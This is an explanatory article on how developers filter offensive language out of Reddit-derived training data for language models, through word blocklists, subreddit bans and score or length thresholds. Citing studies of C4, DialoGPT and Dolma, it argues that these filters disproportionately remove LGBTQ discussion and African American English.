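# Filtering offensive language out of Reddit training data, and what it removes of minority-group discussion

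## How Reddit text reaches language models, and why developers filter it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting what comes next in a corpus, a collection of text put together by their developers. This happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Reddit, a discussion site, has supplied a good deal of this text, both directly and indirectly. Before training starts, developers usually remove material they consider offensive by matching words against lists, dropping whole communities, or running a program that scores each text for rudeness and hate. These steps also remove text that would offend almost nobody, including everyday and affectionate talk by and about minority groups, such as LGBTQ people and speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans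 speak.

### How Reddit works

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject, its own rules and a name that begins with "r/". They range from broad ones like r/politics to very narrow ones like r/birdswitharms, which collects pictures of birds edited to have human arms. Users post links, images or text, and other users comment on the posts or reply to one another. Anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. Its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes, and by default the site shows those with high scores first. Votes also count toward a user's "karma", a running total of approval, though people who build datasets often use the word for the score of a single post.

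Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and can delete posts and ban users, but only within their own community. Administrators, who are Reddit employees, enforce rules for the whole site. According to *To Act or React?* (Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2019), administrators can quarantine an entire subreddit, which keeps it off Reddit's front page and out of its search results, or ban it, which shuts it down. Reddit's rules at that time also required an NSFW ("not safe for work") tag on nudity, pornography and profanity. A tagged post could therefore contain a sex video or just a swear word, and the tag has no particular connection with hate.

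Reddit's bans are also an incomplete record of its hateful communities. Habib and colleagues found that administrators mostly acted after bad press. They banned r/incels in November 2017, after journalists noticed its users encouraging violence against women, and r/WatchPeopleDie in March 2019, after users shared videos of the Christchurch mosque shootings. The researchers also collected 118 subreddits that users and the media had often reported for breaking the rules but that Reddit had neither banned nor quarantined. A developer who excludes only banned subreddits will miss communities like these.

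### Comments as training text, links as a way to choose pages

Developers can train models directly on Reddit comments. For years the usual source was Pushshift, an archive that outside researchers ran and anybody could download. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports about 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments in the archive, from June 2005 to April 2019, across 2.9 million subreddits. Microsoft trained its conversation model DialoGPT on Reddit threads, and the open corpus Dolma also includes Reddit text. Each Pushshift record contains the text, subreddit name, account name and score. Post records also have fields for the NSFW tag and quarantine. The published description of the comment records lists neither field, so a developer who wants to drop comments from NSFW discussions has to look up the post or community they belong to.

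Reddit can also shape a corpus that contains hardly any of its users' own writing. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, by collecting links from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma and saving the linked pages. It used the score as a sign that people had found a page worth reading. WebText contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of English text, much of it news. OpenAI also used a blocklist (a list of words or subreddits used to decide which texts to remove) to leave out links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

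OpenAI did not release WebText, so others rebuilt it from the same recipe. EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication*, the instructions from an open research group for building its own version, OpenWebText2, sets out the steps:

1. Take every link from Pushshift's records of posts.
2. Download the pages.
3. Keep those whose Reddit score is 3 or more.
4. Remove near-duplicates.

Unlike OpenAI, EleutherAI adds up the scores of all the posts that link to a page, so a page that two people posted, for 2 points each, fails OpenAI's test but passes EleutherAI's with a total of 4. EleutherAI also stores the names of the subreddits each link came from. WebText lacks these names, which limits what outsiders can find out about GPT-2's data.

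An offensive-language filter may remove Reddit users' own comments or, when applied to pages linked from Reddit, text that other people wrote and Reddit users upvoted. In the second case, the voting has already influenced which pages are included before the filter runs. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) point out in *RealToxicityPrompts* that Reddit's users skew male, and that choosing pages by their popularity on Reddit biases whose language and views a model learns.

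### Who may use Reddit data now

Free collection of Reddit posts is ending. Reddit signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, which The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) values at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, alleging that the company used bots to copy posts for training. According to Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026), the complaint rests on Reddit's user agreement and related state-law claims, not on copyright, and a federal judge sent it back to a California state court in March 2026. In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, a case that Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticised as a threat to open access in general. MediaPost's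 *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that Reddit accuses the defendants of taking its posts from Google's search results, and that the judge has let the claims go forward.

Reddit is also shutting down its RSS feeds and public data interface. According to company notices quoted in Heer's *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026), the feeds were to stop on November 13, 2026, unregistered apps start to lose access to the interface on January 12, 2027, and the rest of the interface closes in March. Existing agreements stay in force, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Independent researchers studying what filters remove from Reddit will probably have to rely on older archives, and they have no way to inspect what the licensed companies do with newer text.

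### Offensive, toxic, reclaimed

"Offensive language" is the loosest term in this field, covering any wording that readers find insulting, obscene or hateful. "Toxicity" is more exact because software scores it. A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates how likely people are to see a text as rude, hateful or obscene. The best-known one, Google's Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The developer then chooses a threshold and removes any text that scores above it.

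A slur is a word that insults people as members of a group. A slur is reclaimed when the people it targets use it without contempt, and often with pride. An identity mention is a word or name that simply refers to a group or one of its members, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim". Words can move between these categories. For example, "queer" has been a slur and then a reclaimed slur, and for many people it is now an identity mention.

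What matters for filtering is that one word can do very different jobs. Take "dyke", a slur for lesbians, in four invented comments:

- Used as an insult: "Nobody asked you, dyke."
- Quoted: "A man on the bus called me a dyke and the driver just kept driving."
- Reclaimed: "Ten years out and still the loudest dyke at the march."
- Discussed: "Does anyone know when 'dyke' turned into an insult?"

Only the first comment is abuse. In the second, someone reports abuse they suffered, and a model meant to recognise harassment could learn from it. If a filter removes any of the last three, that is a false positive, meaning harmless text marked as offensive. All four contain the same string of letters, so telling them apart requires reading the rest of the sentence, and sometimes knowing who is speaking and where.

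### The case for filtering

Toxic text in training data is a real problem for developers. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over WebText and the OpenWebText Corpus, an earlier public imitation of it, and counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. By that measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, or roughly 340,000 of its about 8 million documents, compared with 2.1% of the OpenWebText Corpus. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of subreddits. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, so the comparison can't show that the blocklist had no effect, but the number of toxic documents left in WebText shows that it missed many.

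The researchers then traced where the links came from. At least 212,000 documents in the OpenWebText Corpus, or 3%, were pages that users had shared in subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined at some point. Because WebText has no record of its links, the researchers could check only the 2.3 million of its documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of those had been shared in one of these subreddits. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared in r/The_Donald, a quarantined pro-Trump forum, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

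These numbers describe web pages that Reddit users linked to, not Reddit comments. A link from a hateful forum can lead to an ordinary newspaper article, although Gehman and colleagues found substantially more toxicity in documents linked from these communities than in the rest. Habib and colleagues still list r/The_Donald as active in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so no blocklist that followed Reddit's own decisions would have excluded it in time. The toxic shares also depend on Perspective. The researchers compared its scores with their own judgements on 100 documents and reported 88% agreement, which is decent, but when toxic documents make up only 2 to 4% of a corpus, even a modest rate of false alarms can distort the count.

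*RealToxicityPrompts* tested whether toxic training text affects the finished model. The researchers cut sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus in half, gave models the first half and scored the toxicity of what they wrote next. In 25 attempts at each opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings. That figure fell to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after further training on toxic ones. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of text changes a model's behaviour. However, 23% is still far from zero, and the experiment gave extra training to an unfiltered model rather than filtering the corpus from the start.

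### The objection, and the difference between text by and text about a group

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, is the best-known statement of the worry that filtering removes minority-group discussion. It argues that internet text already over-represents people with more power, because some groups are online less often, harassment pushes some of them off the big platforms, and the places where they do talk are less likely to end up in a corpus. Filtering then narrows the range of voices further. The paper's example is a list of several hundred "bad words", mostly about sex, that developers used to discard web pages. It grants that such a list may work against pornography and some kinds of hate speech. But the list includes words like "twink", a gay slang term for a slim young man, so using it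 weakens the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. Models are then trained on less text in which people reclaim slurs or describe marginalised identities in a positive light.

The argument and the case for filtering share a main premise, that models pick up attitudes from their training text. If models pick up contempt, they presumably pick up warmth and ordinary familiarity too, and a filter that cannot tell these apart removes some of each. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted smaller corpora that people choose and document with care, so the disagreement is mostly about how much harmless text is removed along with the abuse, and whose text it is. Their paper gives reasons to expect this loss but does not measure it.

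Text can be about a minority group, by its members, or both. An encyclopedia entry on the history of gay bars and a news report on an attack on a mosque are about a group, whoever wrote them. A Black basketball fan's complaint about last night's referee, written in African American English (AAE), is text by a member of a minority group, though it mentions no group. Much text is both, such as a teenager's post asking how to tell her parents she is a lesbian.

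Filters can misjudge both text about minority groups and text written by their members. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers overrated the toxicity of harmless sentences containing an identity mention, such as "I'm a gay man", and others in which they overrated the toxicity of text in African American English (AAE). The first error comes from the topic and the second from the dialect, so fixing one may not fix the other. Researchers can find text about a group, at least roughly, by searching for identity mentions. Text by its members is harder to identify because a Pushshift record includes an account name but not the author's race or sexuality. Researchers have to infer these from dialect, from what people say about themselves or from the subreddit they post in. Each of these clues is sometimes misleading. For instance, straight parents ask for advice in LGBTQ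 communities.

The likely harms also differ. Losing text about a group may lead a model to describe that group poorly, or mainly in the words of outsiders, while losing text by its members may make the model worse at understanding them when they write the way they normally do. Gehman and colleagues warned of the second harm. They said that filtering with Perspective, the tool they had used to measure toxicity, might reduce the amount of text by African American authors and produce models that work worse for users who are not white. They did not test this.

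## Removing text that contains listed words

The simplest filter is a blocklist of words. *Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's blog post, argues against the best-known of these lists but acknowledges that word lists are convenient and easy to run over trillions of words. Anyone can also read a list and see why it removed a text, which is harder with a classifier. Google published the rules for one corpus that it cleaned this way, so outside researchers could rebuild the corpus without the word list and see what the list had removed.

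### The list, the match and the deletion

If the builders of a keyword filter list the word "sex", the filter removes a lot of pornography, but also biology lessons and advice on contraception.

The filter's designer also has to decide what counts as a match. A program that looks for the letters "sex" anywhere will delete text about Essex and string sextets. Matching only whole words avoids this, but the designer still has to define where a word ends. If the program splits words at hyphens, "same-sex marriage" contains a listed word; otherwise, the phrase passes. The filter also needs rules for plurals, capital letters and phrases of several words.

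The developer then decides how much text to delete around each match. If a 3,000-word history of a gay bar quotes one slur shouted from a passing car, deleting the sentence removes perhaps 20 words and leaves a small gap in the story, while deleting the document removes all 3,000. On Reddit the natural unit is a comment, or a comment together with its reply, so each match removes less text.

Microsoft used a word list to filter the Reddit comments on which it trained DialoGPT. In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe splitting chains of comments from 2005 through 2017 into a source (the conversation so far) and a target (the response the model should learn to write). They deleted an exchange if its response contained a phrase on "a large blocklist" of offensive language. They also left out many subreddits that they expected to be offensive, and dropped exchanges for reasons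 unrelated to offensiveness, such as containing a web link, running over 200 words, or having a response with none of the 50 most common English words. The filtered dataset had 147,116,725 exchanges, or 1.8 billion words. Their description of it doesn't give the length of the blocklist or the number of exchanges it alone removed.

DialoGPT's rule checks only the response, so it can keep a slur used as an insult while removing a reply that names the slur to object to it. Suppose one user insults another with a slur, and two people answer. The first writes "Not cool, man." The second writes "Don't call people that," and repeats the slur to make clear which word she means. The rule keeps the first exchange, including the insult, because the response is clean, but removes the second. This is sensible enough for a chatbot, since the response is the part that the model learns to produce.

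### A list written for search suggestions

The best-known word list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock photograph company Shutterstock originally made to keep certain words out of its site's search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock says its staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the selection subjective and invites anyone to add to the list.

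It is reasonable to leave listed words out of a search box's suggestions, because a customer who types "se" and isn't shown "sex" can still finish typing the word. When a filter deletes a page from the training data, however, the model has no other way to learn from that page.

In 2019, Google engineers used the list to filter web pages for a corpus to train a model called T5. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they removed every page containing any word on the list. An equally blunt rule removed every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in computer code and rare in prose. The engineers named the resulting corpus the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

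C4's engineers filtered its text with a public list of over 400 words, which a photo site had compiled with search suggestions in mind. Orr, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), interviewed one of C4's creators, who explained that none of the nine engineers had particular responsibility for the data. They were reluctant to decide for themselves what web content was acceptable, and Google would not have let them release a list of their own. Using a public list let them leave the judgement to somebody else. The creator called it "the best bad option" and described the loss of text by and about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended".

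Other developers copied the method. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the multilingual version of C4 also excluded documents containing a word on the list. For the Dutch model described in *Fietje* (2024), the developer deleted every document containing a word from a strict Dutch list. That list includes "zak", the everyday word for a bag, and the developer admitted that some of the words have harmless meanings. The original list no longer has a maintainer, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many online lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. A longer list catches more abuse, but it is also more likely to flag harmless text.

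A gentler way to use a list is to check only each page's address for banned words. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model's training report, describes using this method on web pages, which removed roughly 1% of the pool. A health leaflet with a listed word in its text passes this step unless its address also contains one.

### What the list removed from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version they made using every filter except the word list. Their results concern web pages, not Reddit comments. The word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

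The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Removed documents averaged some 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This is probably in part because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has a chance p of being on the list, a document of n words passes the filter with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the filter removes about 4% of 430-word documents and about 13% of 1,400-word documents. Words cluster in real text, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a long court judgment is probably more likely to be removed than a short advertisement, whatever their subjects.

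Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and had a program sort them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual, so the list was not mostly removing pornography. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, because the researchers characterised clusters and did not judge each page, and a page in a political cluster can be full of racial abuse.

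Next they looked at text about particular groups. They searched for 22 patterns of identity mentions, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and for each one calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / ( P(mention) × P(removal) ) ]

The value is zero if pages that mention an identity are removed at the same rate as pages in general, and positive if they are removed more often. Sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had the highest values, well above those for racial and ethnic identities.

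Pornographic sites often use words like "lesbian", so a high value alone doesn't prove that the filter removed harmless discussion. Dodge and colleagues therefore also read a random sample of 50 removed documents. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. The percentages suggest that they read 50 documents for each word, which would mean they judged 11 and 18 documents this way. With samples this small, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

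Most of the removed pages with these words were the kind the list was meant to catch. The rest were inoffensive, and removing them is still a large loss for a topic that already has less text. A person could have recognised at a glance that they were inoffensive.

To look for text *by* minority groups, Dodge and colleagues classified documents by dialect, using an existing statistical model. The model had learned which words are typical of areas where many Black, Hispanic or white people live, from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how much a document's wording resembles each group's, and the researchers assigned each document to the group with the highest score.

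| Variety of English, as the model assigned it | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These differences are very large, but they depend on a dialect model trained on tweets and applied to web pages, which are longer and usually more formal. The measurement is also partly circular, because the word list includes the -a spelling of the n-word, which many Black speakers use as a reclaimed slur. A page with that spelling is likely to be classified as AAE and is certain to match the list. A sermon by a Black pastor in standard written English would probably be classified as White-aligned. The 42% is best taken as the removal rate for pages whose wording resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, which is not quite the same as the rate for Black authors.

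Even so, an error in the dialect model would have to be very large to account for the whole sevenfold gap. Later work on other filters supports the same conclusion. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that people would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

### From removal rates to shares

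A removal rate does not directly give a group's place in the finished corpus, because the filter shrinks everybody else's text too. Suppose that a group's writing makes up a share s of the documents before filtering, and that the filter removes a fraction r of it. If K is the fraction of all documents that the filter keeps, the group's new share is

s′ = s(1 − r) / K

In a corpus of 10,000 documents with 100 in AAE, removing documents at C4's rates (42% for AAE and 6.2% for the rest) would leave 58 AAE documents and about 9,286 others. AAE's share of the corpus would fall from 1% to 0.62%, a relative drop of 38%. A filter that removed 42% of all documents would remove just as many AAE documents but leave their share at 1%.

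The formula can also be reversed to estimate how common AAE was before filtering. In the finished C4, Dodge and colleagues assigned 97.8% of documents to White-aligned English, 0.09% to Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% to AAE. Since the word list kept about 92% of all documents and 58% of those in AAE, AAE's share before filtering must have been about 0.11%. The list removed about 185,000 documents in AAE and reduced AAE's share of the corpus by more than a third.

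Dropping the word list would have raised the share of AAE in C4, but only to about 0.11%, or one document in 900. Most of the scarcity therefore has some other cause. People may write less AAE on web pages than in tweets or in conversation, and the dialect model may fail to recognise it in longer texts. Another of C4's rules may also have removed some AAE, because it kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark, which a lot of informal writing omits.

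These rates do not apply directly to Reddit comments, which are much shorter than web pages and probably contain more swearing. The evidence for Reddit is instead about how people use slurs.

### How often a slur on Reddit is an insult

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, searched the Pushshift archive for three slurs and their plurals: one for gay men, one for transgender people, and the n-word. They found 2.6 million comments written between October 2007 and September 2019. They selected 40,000 of these from subreddits that support the targeted groups, subreddits hostile to them, and general ones such as r/AskReddit. Twenty annotators, chosen for their varied ethnicity, gender and sexuality, worked in pairs to label the comments, and the researchers settled disagreements. The researchers discarded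 189 comments as noise. The remaining comments were labelled as follows.

| How the comment uses the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory: shows contempt for a person or group | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Otherwise non-derogatory: quotes or discusses the word, objects to it, recalls abuse, or is sarcastic | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| Homonym: has an unrelated meaning | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% |

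A filter's precision is the share of the text it removes that should have been removed. If the aim is to remove contempt, a list of these three slurs has a precision of about 52% on this sample. Of every 100 comments deleted, about 48 would not express contempt. In one, for example, a man says that strangers shout the word at him almost every day, and in another, someone asks a user to stop saying it.

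The filter's precision varies a lot from word to word. About 59% of the comments containing the slur for gay men or the slur for transgender people were derogatory, compared with only 38% of those containing the n-word. Car owners also commonly use the slur for transgender people as short for "transmission", and skateboarders use it for a curved ramp. This slur accounts for nearly all the homonyms found. About one in seven comments containing it use it in an unrelated sense, so filtering out the word would also delete a fair amount of car advice.

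These numbers can't be taken as rates for Reddit as a whole, because Kurrek and colleagues deliberately sought out supportive communities to capture uses of slurs that a random sample would mostly miss. That probably makes a slur list look less precise than it would be across the whole site. They also labelled a comment with several slurs by its most derogatory use, which has the opposite effect, and their derogatory category includes people insulting themselves.

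The count of reclaimed slurs is almost certainly too low. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 68% of the comments finally labeled as reclaimed uses, compared with 9% of those labeled derogatory. They saw each comment without its thread or the writer's history. When the researchers later reread 100 "derogatory" comments from r/transgendercirclejerk, a parody forum for transgender people, with the full context, they changed 44 of the labels. They had also searched for the n-word only in the spelling that ends in -er. Only 0.16% of those comments were reclaimed uses, but the search left out the -a spelling, where one would expect to find most reclaimed uses.

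The error rate also differs between communities. In hostile subreddits, most comments containing a slur were derogatory, so a slur list would mostly remove the comments it is meant to remove. In general subreddits, about half were derogatory. In supportive subreddits, only a small share were, so the list would mostly delete harmless comments from the places where the targeted people talk to one another.

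### What a list misses

Word filters also let abuse through, because people can write hateful sentences without using slurs. Saleem (2021), in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities*, gives examples from r/CoonTown, a racist subreddit that he used to test a classifier. "Black people are terrible" contains no word that a developer would ban. Another comment predicted that Reddit would soon need a forum for sexual assaults by Black people on the elderly. The classifier missed both comments, even though it had been trained on comments from the same subreddit, and a slur list would have missed them too.

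A word list long enough to catch hate written without slurs would have to include words for the targeted group itself, so it would also delete the group's own discussions. Saleem compared subreddits that attack a group with subreddits that support it and found that the two shared much of their vocabulary, because they discuss the same subjects from opposite sides.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the live-chat moderation tool on the video-streaming site Twitch, by sending more than 100,000 messages through it in private channels. AutoMod uses machine learning, not just a word list, but it relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages overall and 6.8% of those in two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, it blocked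 all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. A filter can therefore be very strict about words and still miss most hate. The percentages depend on Twitch's tool and the researchers' choice of test messages, so they are a poor guide to how much hate a word list would leave in a Reddit corpus.

C4 has the same problem. Orr cites a Washington Post investigation that found text from white supremacist sites in the corpus, and more than 72,000 uses of "swastika". That word is on the blocklist, and Orr doesn't explain why it was still there. The list may have changed after Google used it, or the filter may not have worked exactly as described.

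Altered spellings are a more ordinary way for offensive text to get past a word list. A rule that matches "bitch" will miss "b1tch", "b*tch" and "b i t c h". Users write this way to get around moderators or to quote an insult without spelling it out. Joined words can also get through. One of the r/CoonTown comments in Saleem's thesis fuses a slur for Jews with the name of Israel, and a program that matches only whole words would miss it.

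Developers can catch more abuse by converting digits and symbols into the letters they resemble before matching, or by searching inside longer words. Both measures also flag harmless text. Searching inside longer words finds "sex" in Essex, and reading every 5 as an s turns the A55, a main road in Wales, into "ass".

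## Removing whole subreddits

Developers can also compile a blocklist of subreddits and use a program to remove every post and comment from them, regardless of the text. OpenAI filtered links in a similar way when it built WebText.

A list of slurs would miss a comment such as "They'll never be women, whatever the doctors do," but a developer who knows it was posted in r/GenderCritical can guess the tone of the discussion around it. *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024), a study of how users move between hateful subreddits, describes r/GenderCritical as the most prominent Reddit forum for feminists who see transgender people as a threat to women's spaces. Earlier research found such forums more toxic than mainstream feminist ones. Removing the subreddit removes the comment, along with replies from any trans women who went there to argue.

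### Why the source can be a better guide than the words

Hateful and supportive communities share so much vocabulary that keyword searches are poor at separating them. Thomas, Riehm and colleagues make this point in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), citing *A Web of Hate* (Saleem and others, 2017). The subreddit's name separates the two immediately.

The slur comments that Kurrek and colleagues labelled give some support to removing whole subreddits. A developer who blocked the hostile subreddits in their sample and kept the supportive ones would correctly sort most of the slurs in both, and would keep the reclaimed uses. Sorting by subreddit doesn't help with general subreddits such as r/AskReddit, where insults and harmless uses were about equally common.

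Filtering by source also catches hate expressed in polite language. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that white supremacists' online conversations lack profanity, and advises platforms to give swearing less weight when they look for toxic speech. A subreddit blocklist removes everything from a listed community, including courteous arguments for racial separation.

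Looking up a subreddit's name also takes almost no computing. If the developer publishes the list, people can check whether their own community is on it. A program that looks only at the name can't misclassify African American English (AAE) as rude. But these advantages depend on a good list, and developers rarely compile one by reading the communities.

### Dolma's Reddit pipeline

Dolma is a training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Its first release drew on web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias, and had no Reddit section (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023, *Dolma*). A later version has 377 million Reddit documents, which supply about 3% of its roughly 3 trillion tokens (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*).

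Ai2 took these from Pushshift's monthly files up to March 2023. The researchers tried joining comments into threads, but small test models did better when they trained on each post and comment as a separate document. They then filtered the text:

1. Remove text that a language detector does not recognise as English.
2. Remove comments shorter than 500 characters, posts shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000.
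3. Remove comments with a score below 3.
4. Remove anything that its author deleted, that moderators took down, or that its author labelled "over 18".
5. Remove everything from 26,123 banned or NSFW subreddits.
6. Remove text that toxicity classifiers flag, text with personal details, and duplicates.

The paper says that the Reddit section comes from 378 million posts. That is almost certainly the count after filtering, although the wording suggests the count before it, because Thomas and colleagues counted 733 million posts and 6.17 billion comments in Pushshift by September 2019. Dolma's 377 million documents are about 5.5% of that total, and the archive kept growing until 2023, so the share that survived must be even smaller.

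Soldaini and colleagues don't say how much each step removed. The 500-character minimum probably accounts for a large part, since that is around 85 words and many Reddit comments are a sentence or two. DialoGPT's developers had earlier dropped exchanges of more than 200 words. Two models trained on Reddit may therefore have learned from quite different kinds of writing.

The rule on personal details could also affect support communities. On web pages, Ai2 usually replaced a phone number or email address with a placeholder. For Reddit, the main text of the paper describes deleting the whole document instead, although the appendix describes masking. If the main text is right, a long, kind reply to a suicidal teenager would be removed for including a ten-digit helpline number.

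### The 10% rule

To make the subreddit blocklist, Soldaini and colleagues merged several sources that tracked banned communities. They then added every subreddit in which more than 10% of posts had an NSFW tag.

Judging the community as well as the post is useful in practice because a program that deletes tagged posts individually may leave their comments behind, whereas dropping a pornographic subreddit removes both.

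A support community for survivors of sexual abuse might have 1,000 posts, 110 of which members have tagged because they describe bodies or abuse frankly. Step 4 would remove those 110. Because 11% is over the limit, step 5 would also remove the other 890 posts and every comment in the community, including a question about how to find a therapist and the advice given in reply.

With 100 tagged posts, the same community would be at exactly 10% and could keep the other 900, subject to the remaining filters. One more tag would put it over the limit, and the filter would remove the 899 untagged posts too. A community whose members tag conscientiously can therefore lose far more text than one whose members ignore the rules.

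Small communities are also more exposed to chance. Suppose that members of a subreddit tag 8% of posts in the long run, and that each post is independent of the others. A subreddit with only 50 posts then has about a 21% chance of exceeding the 10% limit, while one with 5,000 posts has practically no chance. The same randomness lets some small communities with a long-run rate above 10% stay under the limit.

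The result depends on who uses the tag and why. Both authors and moderators can tag posts. Because the tag covers all nudity, a photograph of a healing mastectomy scar could get the same label as a sex video. A member might also tag a post so that other survivors can decide whether to read it. Nobody seems to have counted how often real support communities do this. The 11% in the example is invented, and actual rates could be much lower.

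### Bans as a record of hate

Reddit bans communities for many reasons, so banned subreddits may not be a safer choice for removal than NSFW ones. Thomas and colleagues studied eight bans from 2015 to 2018. Their list includes r/fatpeoplehate and r/incels, but also r/GunsForSale, r/SanctionedSuicide and r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum about illegal online markets that had more subscribers than any of the others. Reddit also closes communities that no longer have active moderators, so a list of bans may include harmless ones.

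The "banned subreddits" in a description of a corpus may include gun sales and suicide forums as well as hateful ones. A developer may well want to exclude all of them.

Later lists of subreddits to remove catch more because they can include more of Reddit's bans. Vanian (2020), in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, reported that Reddit banned r/The_Donald and 2,000 other subreddits in June 2020 under a new hate-speech policy. Those bans came too late for GPT-2, but Ai2 could use them for Dolma. However, matching a subreddit's name removes its entire history, even if it was ordinary in 2014 and had only become vicious by 2018. Habib and colleagues found that subreddits keep changing in both membership and subject, and could often predict months ahead which ones would become hateful.

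No published study appears to have measured how much minority-group discussion Dolma's blocklist removes. The list names 26,123 subreddits, less than 1% of the 2.9 million in Pushshift, but this count is a poor measure of how much text is removed because one busy community can contain more text than thousands of abandoned ones.

Ai2 published its list of blocked subreddits as subreddit_blocklist.txt, and every Reddit document in Dolma includes the name of its subreddit. To measure how much minority-group discussion the blocklist removed, a researcher with an old copy of Pushshift could look for LGBTQ, Black, disability and sex-education communities on the list, then count how many of their posts and comments would have passed all the other filters. Including comments that were too short anyway would exaggerate the blocklist's effect. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that Dolma may under-represent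 some online communities, and say that they did not try to adjust the balance of social groups.

### Votes, length and small communities

A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1 from its author's own vote, so it needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes from other people to reach Dolma's minimum of 3. Soldaini and colleagues justify this minimum by citing research that found low scores are more common for comments deep in a thread and for content likely to provoke emotional exchanges.

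Long threads and emotional exchanges are not very good signs of harm. A comment deep in a thread may be the ninth message in which one person patiently helps another. A Muslim woman's account of a job interview that went wrong when she arrived in a headscarf may well provoke an emotional exchange, but it is also the sort of text a model could learn from.

The minimum score also favours subreddits with many readers. If each reader of a decent comment has a 2% chance of upvoting it and nobody downvotes it, the comment has about a 26% chance of getting the two votes it needs from 50 readers and is almost certain to get them from 500. A comment in a small subreddit for deaf gay men could be as good as one in r/AskReddit and still fall short of the minimum.

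The problem in large subreddits is that scores depend on who votes. Reddit's users skew male, as Gehman and colleagues noted, and a comment that irritates most readers will score low even if it is civil. But users also vote down abuse, and the rule then removes text that almost nobody would miss. Without a count of what scored below 3 and why, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

The minimum length might even help some groups. Posts asking for advice about coming out are often long and would pass easily, while one-line jokes in a sports forum would not. But the rule would also remove replies like "So proud of you, sis" and most of the quick back-and-forth where one would expect to find informal AAE. It could increase the share of text *about* minority groups while reducing the share that their members write in their everyday style.

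### What stays in, and leaving Reddit out altogether

Developers who combine these filters can lose most of their data and still keep some hateful content. *GODEL* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft conversation model that reused the Reddit exchanges collected for DialoGPT. The filters included a word list, and they also removed troll replies, such as those with many downvotes, and every subreddit that was banned or marked NSFW. Together they left 25% of the data. If the dataset's 147 million exchanges are what remained, the filters removed roughly 440 million. Peng and colleagues don't report how many of these the subreddit rule removed.

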